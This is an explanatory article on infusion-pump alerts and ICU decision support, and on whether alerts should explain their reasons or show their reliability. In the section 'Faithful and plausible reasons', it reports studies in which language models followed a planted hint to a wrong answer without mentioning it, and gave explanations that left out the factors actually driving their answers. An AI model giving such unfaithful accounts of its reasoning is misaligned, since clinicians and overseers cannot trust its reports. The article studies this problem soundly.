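# How infusion-pump alerts and decision support should justify themselves to intensive care clinicians

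## How infusion pumps and decision support warn and advise clinicians in intensive care

An infusion pump delivers a drug or fluid into a patient's vein at a chosen rate. In intensive care units, most of these pumps contain software that checks each dose a nurse enters and displays a warning when the dose looks wrong. Other software reads the patient's electronic record and may warn a doctor about a dangerous combination of drugs, estimate the risk that the patient will deteriorate, or recommend a treatment. Clinical decision support means software that gives clinicians warnings, predictions or recommendations about a particular patient. The people who design, study and use these systems disagree about what a clinician needs from such a message before acting on it. Some want it to state its reasons, some want proof that it is usually right, and some want most of the messages eliminated.

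An intensive care unit treats patients whose lungs, heart, kidneys or other organs have failed or may soon fail. A typical patient has sepsis, which is organ failure caused by the body's response to infection, and a blood pressure too low to keep the organs alive. A ventilator breathes for the patient. One pump delivers propofol to keep the patient asleep, another delivers fentanyl for pain, and others deliver insulin, antibiotics and fluids. Another pump delivers noradrenaline (norepinephrine in the United States), a vasopressor, which is a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Noradrenaline acts within minutes and wears off about as fast, so the patient needs it continuously. The dose also has to be right, because too little leaves the organs short of blood, and too much can raise blood pressure dangerously and cut the blood supply to the hands, feet and gut.

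A doctor prescribes the drug, usually with a target blood pressure and a range of doses. The nurse programs the pump and then raises or lowers the dose to hold the target, which clinicians call titration. The manufacturer Baxter states on its product page, *Dose IQ Safety Software*, that dose or rate changes make up 90% of all programming on high-risk infusions. Baker, Campbell and Petrovic, in *Proper Titration Orders Are Essential for Patient Safety*, describe adjustable continuous infusions as particularly prone to error, with worse consequences than other medication errors. The most common fault they report is an order without dose limits, or a failure to keep to them.

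### Programming a smart pump

A smart pump is an infusion pump that checks a programmed dose against a drug library, the hospital's own list of drugs, concentrations and dose limits. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a non-profit that collects reports of medication errors, reports in its *Guidelines for Optimizing Safe Implementation and Use of Smart Infusion Pumps* (2020) that nearly all US hospitals now use smart pumps. A team of hospital staff writes and approves the library, as BD's *Alaris System 8015* explains for one widely used pump, so two hospitals with identical pumps can have different limits for the same drug.

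Many nurses still enter everything by hand. ECRI, a US organisation that investigates hazards in medical technology, breaks manual programming into five steps.

1. The nurse selects the care area, for example adult intensive care. The choice determines which drugs and limits apply.
2. The nurse selects the drug and its concentration. According to Baxter's *Spectrum IQ Operator’s Manual*, the user of that pump types the first two letters of the drug's name, picks from a list, and then confirms the concentration on a separate screen.
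3. The nurse enters the patient's weight, if the dose depends on it. A hospital can set the Spectrum IQ to require the weight twice, with the first entry hidden.
4. The nurse enters either the dose (say, micrograms per kilogram per minute) or the flow rate in millilitres per hour. The pump calculates the other.
5. The nurse enters the volume to deliver or the duration, and again the pump calculates the other.

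The software compares the dose with the library. If the dose lies inside the limits, no warning appears and the nurse starts the infusion.

A soft limit is a dose limit that triggers a warning the user may override. On the Spectrum IQ, the nurse presses "yes" to accept the dose or "no" to enter another. The user cannot override a hard limit within the drug library and must enter a different dose to continue there. A step-change alert compares the new rate with the current one and appears when the difference exceeds a percentage that the hospital can set for each drug. Baxter's *Spectrum IQ Infusion System* advertises this alert as built into only its Spectrum pumps.

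Overriding an alert means continuing with the original action after the alert appears. An override may be right or wrong. For example, if a patient in severe shock needs a dose of noradrenaline above the soft limit, the nurse is right to press "yes".

Clinicians can bypass hard limits too. The Joint Commission's *Optimizing smart infusion pump safety with DERS* (2021), a safety alert from an organisation that accredits US hospitals, notes that a clinician who meets a hard limit can program the drug as a basic infusion, outside the library. (DERS stands for dose error reduction software, the part of the pump that does the checking.) BD's Alaris user manual describes this mode as typical for drugs missing from the library, investigational drugs and emergencies. None of the library's limits apply in it. Baxter's version keeps a few checks, including a step-change alert fixed at 101%.

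How often staff run infusions outside the library varies widely. Baxter advertises that an average of 97% of infusions run inside it within a month of installation. In *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units*, Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues (2026) counted 35,738 infusions across five units of a hospital in Bogotá during 2023, the hospital's first full year with Baxter's monitoring platform. Only 66% ran inside the library, so its dose limits did not apply to the other third.

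### A tenfold error

The following case is invented, and so are its limits. A patient weighing 70 kg has a prescription for noradrenaline at 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute (mcg/kg/min). The syringe holds 80 mcg in each millilitre. The flow rate follows from the dose, the weight, the sixty minutes in an hour and the concentration:

0.1 × 70 × 60 ÷ 80 = 5.25 mL/h

The nurse enters a noradrenaline dose of 1.0 mcg/kg/min instead of 0.1. The pump calculates 52.5 mL/h, ten times the intended flow. The hospital's library has a soft limit of 0.5 mcg/kg/min and a hard limit of 2.0, so the pump displays a warning but permits the dose. If the nurse presses "yes", the patient receives 70 mcg a minute instead of 7.

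| Dose entered (mcg/kg/min) | Flow rate (mL/h) | Response of the invented pump |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (as prescribed) | 5.25 | No alert |
| 0.4 | 21 | No alert |
| 1.0 | 52.5 | Soft-limit alert; the nurse may override |
| 10 | 525 | Hard-limit alert; the nurse must change the dose |

The pump gives no alert for a fourfold overdose, because some patients need 0.4. If the infusion is already running at 0.1 when the nurse enters 1.0 by mistake, the entry is also a 900% increase, which a pump with a step-change alert could catch. When the nurse is setting up a new infusion, the pump has no current rate to compare with the entry.

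The Joint Commission lists misplaced decimal points among the most common programming errors, along with confusion between dose and rate, wrong weights, wrong units and the wrong choice of drug. ECRI describes a patient who received propofol at 30 mL/h, which was 87 mcg/kg/min, while a resident doctor believed the dose was 30 mcg/kg/min. Propofol lowers blood pressure, and the patient had become hypotensive and needed noradrenaline at 0.2 mcg/kg/min, partly to counter the unnoticed overdose.

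Tighter limits would catch more of these errors. The Bogotá units had a hard limit for noradrenaline of 0.8 mcg/kg/min, which would have stopped the invented nurse. Their pumps blocked 270 noradrenaline entries in the year, with attempted doses from 0.9 to 280 mcg/kg/min. A dose of 280 can only be a mistake, but 0.9 might be a slip or might be what a doctor wanted for a patient in extreme shock. The study did not establish which blocked entries were errors. *Optimization of intelligent infusion pump technology to minimize vasopressor pump programming errors* (2017) examined 65,680 vasopressor entries from before and after five hospitals introduced upper hard limits. The rate of alerts fell afterwards, but overdoses may not have fallen with it.

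In *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology*, Mamdani, Walker and colleagues (2026) report the views of a panel of pharmacists and informatics specialists from the United States and Canada. They observe that hospitals often set broad limits to keep warnings down and to fit the widest range of patients, and that this leaves room for overtreatment within those limits.

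### What the screen shows and what it omits

Pump alerts are short. The *Alaris Infusion Pump Learning Guide* (2011), which Kingston General Hospital in Canada produced for its nurses, reproduces the soft-limit message, "Dose exceeds Guardrails® limit", followed by the figure and "Proceed?" (Guardrails is the checking software's brand name). The hard-limit message is the same but adds the word "Hard", and the nurse must then select "Reprogram". After a nurse overrides an alert, the pump continues to display a reminder. The Alaris shows a row of upward arrows for a high dose and has a key that lists every limit the infusion has exceeded. The Spectrum IQ shows the drug's name and dose in red, with the letters HI beside them.

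The invented nurse learns only that 1.0 is above 0.5. The message does not include the prescribed dose, which would have exposed the slip at once, or say that 1.0 is exactly ten times that dose. It also omits the patient's blood pressure, the hospital's reason for choosing 0.5, and how often nurses who saw the same warning had made a mistake. Some of this information is unavailable to the pump. Narváez-Martínez and colleagues note that a smart pump working alone cannot detect the wrong patient, a dose that differs from the order, a change in the patient's condition or an accidental change in the drug's concentration.

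Training has to fill this gap. The Kingston guide tells the nurse to verify the care area, drug and dose, then consider whether the order is clinically appropriate, with a colleague's help if necessary, before overriding the alert. If in doubt, the nurse calls the doctor. For a hard limit, the nurse repeats the checks and, if the order does exceed the limit, asks the doctor for a new one. In the invented case, the nurse would find the error when verifying the dose, provided they looked at the prescription and not just the pump.

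A message can also mislead by being brief. Suppose the nurse enters the right dose, 0.1, but types the concentration as 8 mcg/mL when the syringe holds 80. The pump runs faster to compensate for the apparently weaker solution, at 52.5 mL/h. The patient gets the same tenfold overdose as before, while the screen shows a dose of 0.1. A library with limits on concentration may produce a "low concentration" warning here, but Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes how a nurse may dismiss it as inconsequential. The word "low" sounds safe, but here it signals an overdose. The newsletter and ISMP both recommend replacing the soft limit with a hard one. The Alaris manual shows another approach, a concentration alert that displays the amount of drug, the volume of fluid, the resulting concentration and the limit, with a key for more information.

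ECRI recommends that nurses compare both the dose and the flow rate on the pump with the patient's medication record before starting an infusion. This check can reveal the concentration error, in which the dose matches but the flow rate does not, without a better message from the pump.

Integrating the pump with the electronic record removes much of the typing. Once a pharmacist has validated the doctor's order, it fills in the drug, concentration and dose, and the nurse reviews and accepts the values. With such a link, the prescribed 0.1 would have reached the pump without anyone keying it in. The Joint Commission cites a 2013 study in which ECRI judged that dose-checking software could have prevented 28% of infusion errors and that integration could have averted 75% of the reported problems. Mamdani and colleagues report that only 9 to 15% of US hospitals had this integration as of 2021.

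### Rules, predictions and dosing advice

The alerts discussed so far are messages that question or recommend a decision. An alarm signals that the patient or device needs attention, for example because of low blood pressure or a blocked line. Pumps produce both. Mamdani and colleagues cite an analysis that found an average of two operational alarms per infusion and one programming alert per 48 infusions.

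The alerts come from quite different kinds of software. The pump's limits are fixed rules that people wrote in advance. So are the drug-interaction checks in prescribing software, which compare each new drug against a list of pairs that doctors should not combine, or should combine only with care. Anyone can state exactly why a fixed rule produced its message. For example, the nurse entered 1.0, which is above the limit of 0.5. It may be unclear why the committee chose 0.5, but a pharmacist could explain the reason.

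Learned predictions come from a statistical model that developers fit to the records of thousands of past admissions. The fitting procedure finds combinations of heart rate, laboratory results, age and other measurements that tended to precede outcomes such as sepsis or death. The model then gives each new patient a risk score, and an alert appears if the score crosses a threshold. ChartWATCH, a system of this type at Unity Health Toronto, predicts which patients will need intensive care. According to Mamdani and colleagues, the hospital developed it after a study found that physicians who tried to predict death or the need for intensive care were right less than a third of the time. An engineer can retrace every calculation that led to a score, but the calculations do not amount to a clinical reason, because the score may depend on hundreds of small interacting contributions that a doctor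 would not recognise as an argument.

Learned dosing advice goes a step further and recommends a treatment. The best-known example in intensive care is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues at Imperial College London described in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. It suggests doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor for patients with sepsis, using reinforcement learning, in which software learns a course of action from the rewards that follow. The developers cut the records of past intensive care patients into four-hour steps and summarised the patient at each step by 48 variables, such as blood pressure and laboratory values. They then used a clustering procedure to sort these summaries into 750 groups of similar patients, or "states". They divided the fluid and vasopressor doses into five levels each, which makes 25 possible combined treatments. From the records they estimated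 how likely a patient in each state was to move to every other state after each treatment. A path that ended in survival earned 100 points and one that ended in death lost 100. The software worked backwards from those endings to calculate the average points expected from each treatment in each state, and it recommends the treatment with the highest figure. If it favours more noradrenaline for a given patient, the reason is that the calculation associates that dose with better survival among past patients in the same group. This does not establish that the dose caused the survival, because doctors chose those doses for reasons that the 48 variables may not capture. Researchers have since shown such advice to intensive care doctors in experiments. A doctor would still have to prescribe the dose and a nurse would have to program it.

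Mamdani and colleagues, publishing in March 2026, knew of no AI algorithm that had been implemented in a smart pump. This reflects what one panel knew, not a survey of the market, but its members work with pumps and hospital software at large institutions. They did find retrospective studies, including one that used machine learning to predict pump failures from inspection data. Their proposals range from software that reviews overrides to find badly chosen limits, which they think is attainable soon, to pumps that adjust the dose using the patient's measurements, which they consider a distant goal. For now, nurses at the pump get alerts based on fixed rules, and clinicians see the output of learned models in the electronic record or on a separate screen.

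### Reasons, grounds and habits of response

An explanation is information about why the system produced this output for this patient. A justification is whatever gives a clinician good grounds to act on the output, and it may or may not include an explanation. In the noradrenaline case, "Dose exceeds limit" explains the alert completely and accurately but gives the nurse little help in deciding whether this patient should have 1.0. A glance at the prescription would settle that question without explaining anything about the software. A nurse who knew that nine in ten such warnings had caught a real mistake would also have strong grounds to stop and check.

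Alert fatigue occurs when clinicians pay less attention to alerts after many that required no action. *Optimizing the use of dose error reduction software on intravenous infusion pumps* (Hughes, Cole and Tims, 2024), a study at a children's hospital, links it to staff resistance and unsafe workarounds. The nurse in the invented example may have correctly pressed "yes" for three other patients that day, and may press it again out of habit.

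Automation bias is over-reliance on an automated suggestion. A clinician may follow wrong advice, as when a doctor accepts a recommended dose that does not suit the patient. A clinician may also miss a problem that the system did not flag. If the nurse had entered 0.4 instead of 1.0, no alert would have appeared, and the nurse might have taken the lack of an alert as approval. Designers aim for appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

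Alert fatigue leads clinicians to ignore good alerts, while automation bias leads them to accept bad ones, so a change that reduces one problem can worsen the other. There are four positions on how to respond. Advocates of explanation want alerts to give reasons that clinicians can check against the patient's condition. Others say clinicians instead need evidence of how reliable an alert is, much as they trust laboratory tests without inspecting the chemistry. Critics of the number of alerts would remove most of them, arguing that a warning that is rare and usually right needs little justification. Some researchers want software to present the evidence for and against each option, rather than recommend one, and let the clinician decide.

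## The view that an alert should give its reasons

The case for reasons begins with responsibility. A nurse who overrides a pump's warning answers for the dose that follows, and a doctor who follows a recommended treatment answers for its effects. At its strongest, the argument has five steps:

1. Clinicians answer for the decision, so they need grounds that they could defend to a colleague, a patient's family or an inquiry.
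2. They know things the system does not, such as how the patient looks, or that somebody changed the syringe a minute ago.
3. A bare warning gives them nothing to set against that knowledge, so they can only obey it or dismiss it.
4. A stated reason lets them compare the two. They can reject an alert whose reason they know to be false, and act on one whose reason they had overlooked.
5. Reasons therefore improve decisions. They also expose the system's errors, which someone can then correct.

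Suppose software predicts that a patient will collapse, mainly because the monitor recorded a very low blood pressure at 14:05. The nurse knows the reading was false, having been drawing blood at that moment through the arterial line, the tube in an artery that also measures the pressure. If the alert gave only a risk score, a doctor would have to reassess the whole patient. If it also shows the reading behind the prediction, the nurse can dismiss the alert in seconds. The argument is weakest in assuming that clinicians will use a reason because they can, since a busy nurse may read it without checking it against anything.

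### What clinicians ask for

Programmers of medical software held this view long before machine learning reached intensive care. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, applied if-then rules to advise doctors on infections. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues argue that experts are more likely to accept such a program if it can explain its actions. In *An analysis of physician attitudes regarding computer-based clinical consultation systems*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) asked physicians what they wanted from these programs, and the physicians ranked the ability to explain first.

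Many developers of intensive care models now share the view that an alert should give its reasons. *Explainable Machine Learning for Prediction of Future High-Severity States* argues that physicians are less likely to rely on predictions that nobody can explain, because they must justify their clinical decisions and are accountable for them. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, an article on critical care that argues both sides, asks how doctors can take responsibility for a decision based on a model they do not fully understand. It compares an explanation to hearing how a colleague arrived at a second opinion.

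*Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (Clark, Wragg and colleagues, 2024) reports two online group interviews of about 35 minutes with seven resident doctors and nurses from the intensive care unit of a teaching hospital in Bristol. The interviews used two invented patients as prompts, and much of the discussion was about when a patient could move to an ordinary ward. One doctor was "really uncomfortable being recommended an action by the system" and preferred to see the data and decide. Another would distrust software that repeatedly flagged a patient as ready to leave, but would put more trust in a list of factors in favour of the move. A third wanted a flag that named the organ systems preventing the move, since doctors already work through a chart by organ system. The participants asked for a short summary, with the detail a click away.

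The group also gave examples that support the claim that clinicians have knowledge the system lacks. One member said that a doctor has to stand at the end of the bed and look at the patient. Delirium, for example, may require a nurse's constant attention, which the data hardly capture. A nurse pointed out that a blood pressure of 120/80 is abnormal for some patients. But the group was small and included no consultants, and a discharge decision leaves far more time for reading than a warning that interrupts a nurse at the pump.

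The trade article *Explainable AI Visualisations for ICU Intubation Risk* reports a University of Manchester study of how to display a model's reasons on screen. Xian, Mehandjiev and colleagues developed a model that predicts whether a patient will soon need intubation, the insertion of a breathing tube. They used the records of 4,608 patients, with ten measurements over seven hours, and displayed the model's reasons in three ways. A force plot showed how inputs pushed the risk up or down over time, a bar chart showed the inputs' contributions, and a heatmap showed these contributions as a grid of coloured cells. The researchers recruited 206 clinicians through the survey platform Prolific, tested whether they could read the displays, and asked how useful they found them. The heatmap did best on perceived usefulness and fit with clinical work. These results are evidence about comprehension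 and preference, and do not show whether a heatmap helps doctors decide correctly which patients to intubate.

### Four ways to give a reason

A rule trace displays the rule the software applied and the facts that satisfied it. For the invented noradrenaline error, a trace would list the drug, the care area, the dose of 1.0 mcg/kg/min and the rule "warn above 0.5". The nurse can check every item, but the trace does not explain why the limit is 0.5. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* notes the same gap in MYCIN, which could not answer a "why" question that asked for the justification of a rule. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) tried to go further with a prototype that reasoned from causal rules and adjusted its explanations to the user. On a pump, the equivalent justification would be a sentence from the committee that wrote the drug library, perhaps that any dose above 0.5 calls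 for a senior doctor's review.

Learned models have no such rule to display. Feature attribution instead gives each input a share of the credit for the output. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced. It uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings according to what each player adds. The share of input i is

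φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. v(S) is the model's prediction when the inputs in S have this patient's values and the rest have ordinary ones. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when i joins the set. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the fraction of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. So the formula adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the change in the prediction when i is added.

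Take an invented model with two inputs. It predicts a 0.10 risk of death for a patient with normal blood pressure and normal lactate, a substance that often builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. With low blood pressure alone the risk is 0.30, with high lactate alone it is 0.20, and with both it is 0.50. Two inputs allow two orders, each with a weight of one half:

| Order of adding the inputs | Credit to blood pressure | Credit to lactate |
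|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure, then lactate | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 |
| Lactate, then blood pressure | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley share) | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The shares add up to 0.40, the gap between this patient's risk and the baseline. On its own, one abnormality would add 0.20 and the other 0.10. Together they add a further 0.10, which the calculation splits equally between them.

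At the bedside, these numbers are usually shown as bars. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) describes a typical chart in which red bars show inputs that raise the risk of death, blue bars show those that lower it, and longer bars show larger contributions. *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis* gives the example of an intensive care patient with a predicted mortality of 0.84. SHAP attributed 0.31 of that to the patient's ratio of C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation) to albumin (a blood protein).

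The Shapley value is appealing because it leaves no choice about how to divide the credit. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) explains that Lundberg and Lee showed that only one additive division satisfies three conditions. The baseline and the shares must add up to the prediction, an absent input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. The exact calculation requires four predictions for two inputs, but about 280 trillion for 48, the number of variables in the AI Clinician. Software therefore often approximates, commonly by treating the inputs as independent. In sepsis, lactate tends to rise as blood pressure falls, so the approximation may rely on combinations of values that hardly any real patient has.

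The baseline for an explanation also matters. A doctor who receives an alert at noon may want to know what has changed since the morning, rather than why this patient is sicker than an ordinary one. *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (2019) takes this approach, using the example of an alert that appears when a patient's risk of death has risen by at least half and now exceeds 0.2. It restricts the explanations to laboratory results and vital signs because a feature can be relevant to the risk without making a good explanation. Age raises the risk, but it cannot explain an increase since the morning.

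A counterfactual explanation states what change would have led to a different output. *Temporal Sepsis Modeling* (2026) describes a method for finding the smallest change in a patient's inputs that would reverse the model's prediction. Suppose the two-input model triggers an alert above 0.25. The prediction would have been 0.20 with normal blood pressure, too low for an alert, but 0.30 with normal lactate, which would still have triggered one. The screen could therefore read "No alert if blood pressure were normal". This is easier to check than a pair of bars, and the nurse who drew blood at 14:05 can see from it that one false reading accounts for the alert.

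The remaining method is to show similar past patients. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, describe a sepsis model suited to this, trained on 21,065 patients. For each four-hour period, it finds the past patients most like the present one and uses them to estimate the risk of death in hospital under twelve combinations of fluid and vasopressor treatment. A screen could display those patients, the doses they received and how many survived. A doctor might then object that this patient has heart failure and none of them did. The display would not show why the software counts these patients as similar, because a neural network learned the measure of similarity.

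### Faithful and plausible reasons

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes the computation that produced the output, and plausible if it convinces the reader. "Dose exceeds limit" is faithful because the pump did compare the dose with a limit. But a risk score might rise because a doctor ordered an extra blood test, while the screen shows "rising lactate" as the reason. Any intensive care doctor would find that plausible. The argument for giving reasons depends on doctors comparing what they know about the patient with what the model used, and a doctor who checked the lactate would be checking something the model did not use.

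SHAP can fail in this way. It is applied after the fact, and *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* warns that such methods may rely on different features from the model they describe. Different methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same output, which Rahman calls the "disagreement problem". The problem is more acute with language models, because they can write a fluent reason for almost any answer.

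Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded, on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Each model had to set out its reasoning in up to five steps and quote the words in the question that supported each step. The researchers then blanked out the quoted words for one step at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. This does not prove that the stated reasons were false, because a sound diagnosis may rest on several findings and still hold without any one of them. In another test, whose result is harder to excuse, the researchers added a hint that named a wrong answer. The models chose that answer in 74% to 85% of cases, but Claude mentioned the hint about half the time and the other two almost never did.

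*Walk the Talk?* (2025) found similar omissions in older models. On one medical question, a model's explanations seldom mentioned the patient's mental state on arrival, one of the facts that most affected its answer. A hospital also cannot assume that an accurate model gives true reasons. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that, across 150 examination questions, correct answers often came with less faithful reasoning than incorrect ones. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that asking a language model to explain itself does not ensure that the explanation is faithful.

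Two studies from 2026 used language models to explain intensive care predictions in words. In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model a patient's data and the risk of death predicted by a separate statistical model. They compared the factors in its explanation with the three inputs that SHAP ranked highest. They measured overlap by dividing the number of factors on both lists by the number on either, so two lists of three with one factor in common would score 0.2. The average was 0.17, and half the explanations had no factor in common with SHAP. The explanations still scored 0.67 out of 1 for clinical plausibility. Explanations from a four-step version that consulted clinical guidelines scored slightly higher for plausibility, at 0.70, but overlapped less with SHAP, at 0.08.

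The comparison covered only 14 patients. The language model also never received the SHAP values, so it had no information about which factors had shaped the statistical model's prediction. It could only write a reasonable account of why such a patient might die. A doctor might find that account useful, but it would not help them judge the prediction.

In *Enhancing large language model clinical support information with machine learning risk*, Yeh, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write reports on 120 intensive care admissions, and another language model scored the reports for quality out of 100. Giving GPT-4o a statistical model's predicted risk and SHAP values raised the average score by 1.2 to 5.3 points, depending on the instructions. The scale rates qualities such as applicability and comprehensiveness, so a higher score does not establish that a report weighted the factors as the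 statistical model did.

*EviGen* (2026) aims to give reasons that a reader can verify. Each factor in its explanation comes with a quotation from the patient's record and a brief comment. A text search confirms that the quotation appears in the record, and a language model checks that the comment follows from the quotation and adds no new facts. An explanation is accepted only if it passes all 22 checks. These checks alone cannot show that the quoted fact influenced the prediction. But they do give the clinician a real record entry to look up, and a nurse deciding whether to act may find a genuine abnormal result more useful than an accurate account of how the software made its prediction.

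### An interface for ventilator settings

Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026), in *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, asked intensive care staff to evaluate several kinds of reason in a mock-up. The Dresden team designed it for software that will recommend ventilator settings. Future users had earlier picked five of 17 types of explanation. A warning about unusual input values appeared beside the recommendation, along with the system's certainty, shown as a traffic light and a percentage. A second screen listed the measurements available to the software, showed feature importance as a bar chart, and gave an if-then rule that approximated the model's reasoning.

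Four resident physicians and four nurses examined the mock-up in separate sessions, so that the doctors would not sway the nurses. Each group discussed the displays, answered questions about their meaning and chose between versions, and then each person rated them. Both groups correctly read the list of available measurements and the feature-importance chart, finding, for example, the input with an importance of 80%. The physicians also read the if-then rule correctly, but unanimously wanted it removed. They feared that it made the model look simpler than it was, and that inexperienced staff would learn unvalidated rules from it. One wrote "False security". The researchers then left the rule out of the nurses' session.

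The nurses mostly agreed that the feature-importance chart was easy to understand, but tended to disagree that it suited clinical work. One wrote that it was irrelevant to their daily work, and another wanted it shown only on demand. Jung and colleagues suggest that nurses, who monitor patients constantly and make rapid adjustments, need something brief that they can act on. All four nurses had at least nine years in intensive care and said they had a lot of experience with ventilator settings, so inexperience does not explain their doubts.

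The nurses did want some reasons. They liked the warning about unusual inputs, asked to see the exact value that had triggered it, and wanted to be able to correct that value if it was wrong. The physicians considered the exact value unimportant. The study cannot establish how nurses and physicians differ in general, because each group had four people and answered collectively, with no patient to treat. The physicians had also helped to develop the system. Still, the nurses' request closely matches the argument for giving reasons, because a nurse at the bedside is well placed to know that a reading is false.

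### From a reason to an action

One of the Dresden physicians wrote about feature importance, "Which consequences should be drawn?" An attribution does not answer this by itself, because it describes how a model's output depends on its inputs, and the model learned associations, which may not be causal. In the two-input example, low blood pressure has a share of 0.25. Raising the pressure with noradrenaline would not necessarily cut the patient's risk of death by 0.25, since both the low pressure and the risk may come from an infection that noradrenaline does not treat. Likewise, the counterfactual "No alert if blood pressure were normal" is true of the model, but a doctor could easily misread it as advice.

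*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes an extreme case in which a visit from a priest was one of the strong predictors in a model of death in intensive care. Preventing the visit would not save the patient. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of sepsis models, found explanation methods in 64 studies. Most of these studies ranked the inputs across all patients, and few connected the explanation with a treatment decision.

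Advocates can reply that reasons are meant to help a clinician judge the output, not choose the treatment. For example, a doctor who saw the priest's visit at the top of the list would know that the model had picked up the staff's own belief that the patient was dying, and would give the score little weight as new evidence. A reason can also draw attention to a treatable problem, such as a rising potassium level that nobody had noticed.

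This reply is convincing when the reason is strange or new to the clinician, but weaker when the chart lists low blood pressure and high lactate for a patient everyone already knows is in shock. Also, a closer look at the model's workings exposed the priest's visit, which is a stronger argument for giving explanations to the people who test a model than for putting them on every alert.

### Rewording the pump's alert

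For a programming error, a reason can lead directly to an action. Suppose the noradrenaline is running at the prescribed 0.1 mcg/kg/min, and the nurse changes an empty syringe and re-enters the dose as 1.0. Instead of citing only the limit, the message could name the likely slip:

> Noradrenaline 1.0 mcg/kg/min is 10 times the current dose and the order (both 0.1). Check the decimal point. Change dose, or give 1.0?

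The nurse can quickly check this against the prescription. The pump already holds the current dose, but it has the order only if the hospital has linked it to the electronic record, which few US hospitals had done by 2021. Many noradrenaline orders specify a range, so the software would have to compare the entry with the top of the range. The message should be worded as a question, because a doctor at the bedside of a collapsing patient may have just called for 1.0 and not yet entered the order.

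The new wording may also fail to give the pump's actual reason for the alert. If the pump issues the warning because 1.0 exceeds the soft limit of 0.5, then "10 times the current dose" is true and useful but is not why the alert appeared. The designer could include the limit in the message or make the tenfold change a separate trigger. A separate trigger would also catch a slip from 0.04 to 0.4, which stays below the soft limit, but it would produce more alerts.

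Giving a reason would improve the misleading "low concentration" warning even more. When the nurse types 8 mcg/mL for a syringe that holds 80 mcg/mL, the message could read "If the syringe holds the standard 80 mcg/mL, the patient will get 10 times the dose shown".

General guidance on warnings recommends including a signal word for the urgency, the hazard, its consequence, and an instruction. *Evidence-based usability design principles for medication alerting systems* (Marcilly, Ammenwerth and colleagues, 2018) sets out principles for drug alerts. Existing alerts often fall short of such guidance. *Reliability, ease of use and usefulness of I-MeDeSA* applied a checklist of warning-design principles to seven Australian systems and concluded that their alerts need significant redesign. *Alerts for community pharmacist-provided medication therapy management* found that the text of pharmacists'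 alerts and the corrective actions they offer could be improved, but nobody had yet tested its recommendations.

There is less evidence from pumps. In *A Summative Usability Evaluation of an Infusion Pump Through Simulation-Based Testing*, nurses finished every operating task within three minutes but gave some inaccurate answers on knowledge tasks. The researchers tested only one version of one pump, so their results cannot separate the effect of its wording from the effects of its other features. A simple simulation could test the wording directly. Nurses would face the tenfold error with either the old message or the new one, along with some correct but unusually high doses. Researchers would count the errors the nurses caught and the correct doses they wrongly changed.

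## The view that an alert should show how reliable it is

Some researchers want clinicians to judge software as they judge drugs, by its results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century though its mechanism is still uncertain. They rely on both because patients who take them do better. On this view, a doctor who sees a sepsis alert mainly needs to know how often such alerts are right, and hospitals should find out through validation, which means testing the system on patients whose outcomes are known.

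### Validation against explanation

Supporters of validation point out that plausible theories have often misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. Researchers also had hopes for high doses of vitamins, but stopped one trial early because people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer and died more often. Supporters of validation argue that a convincing explanation is likewise weak evidence that an alert is right. A hospital that insists on explanations may also choose a less accurate model because staff can understand it, and will then miss patients whom the more accurate model would have caught.

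Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods are unlikely to produce trust, transparency or less bias in decisions about individual patients, and they recommend rigorous validation instead. SHAP's feature attributions help to show why, because they add up even when the prediction is wrong. A bar chart that credits 0.25 of a patient's risk to low blood pressure does not show whether the total is correct.

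The best-known counterexample is a neural network that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma than for others. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment improved their survival. A doctor who used the prediction to decide who needed less care would have endangered them. The researchers who reported the problem therefore preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and change the weight given to asthma.

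Supporters of validation reply that the score accurately predicted the risk of death under usual care, and that the error would be using it for a different decision. They want regulators to approve a system only for the decisions it has been tested on, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. This answers the objection only if the people who design the tests foresee the misuse, and a readable model is one way to find misuses they missed.

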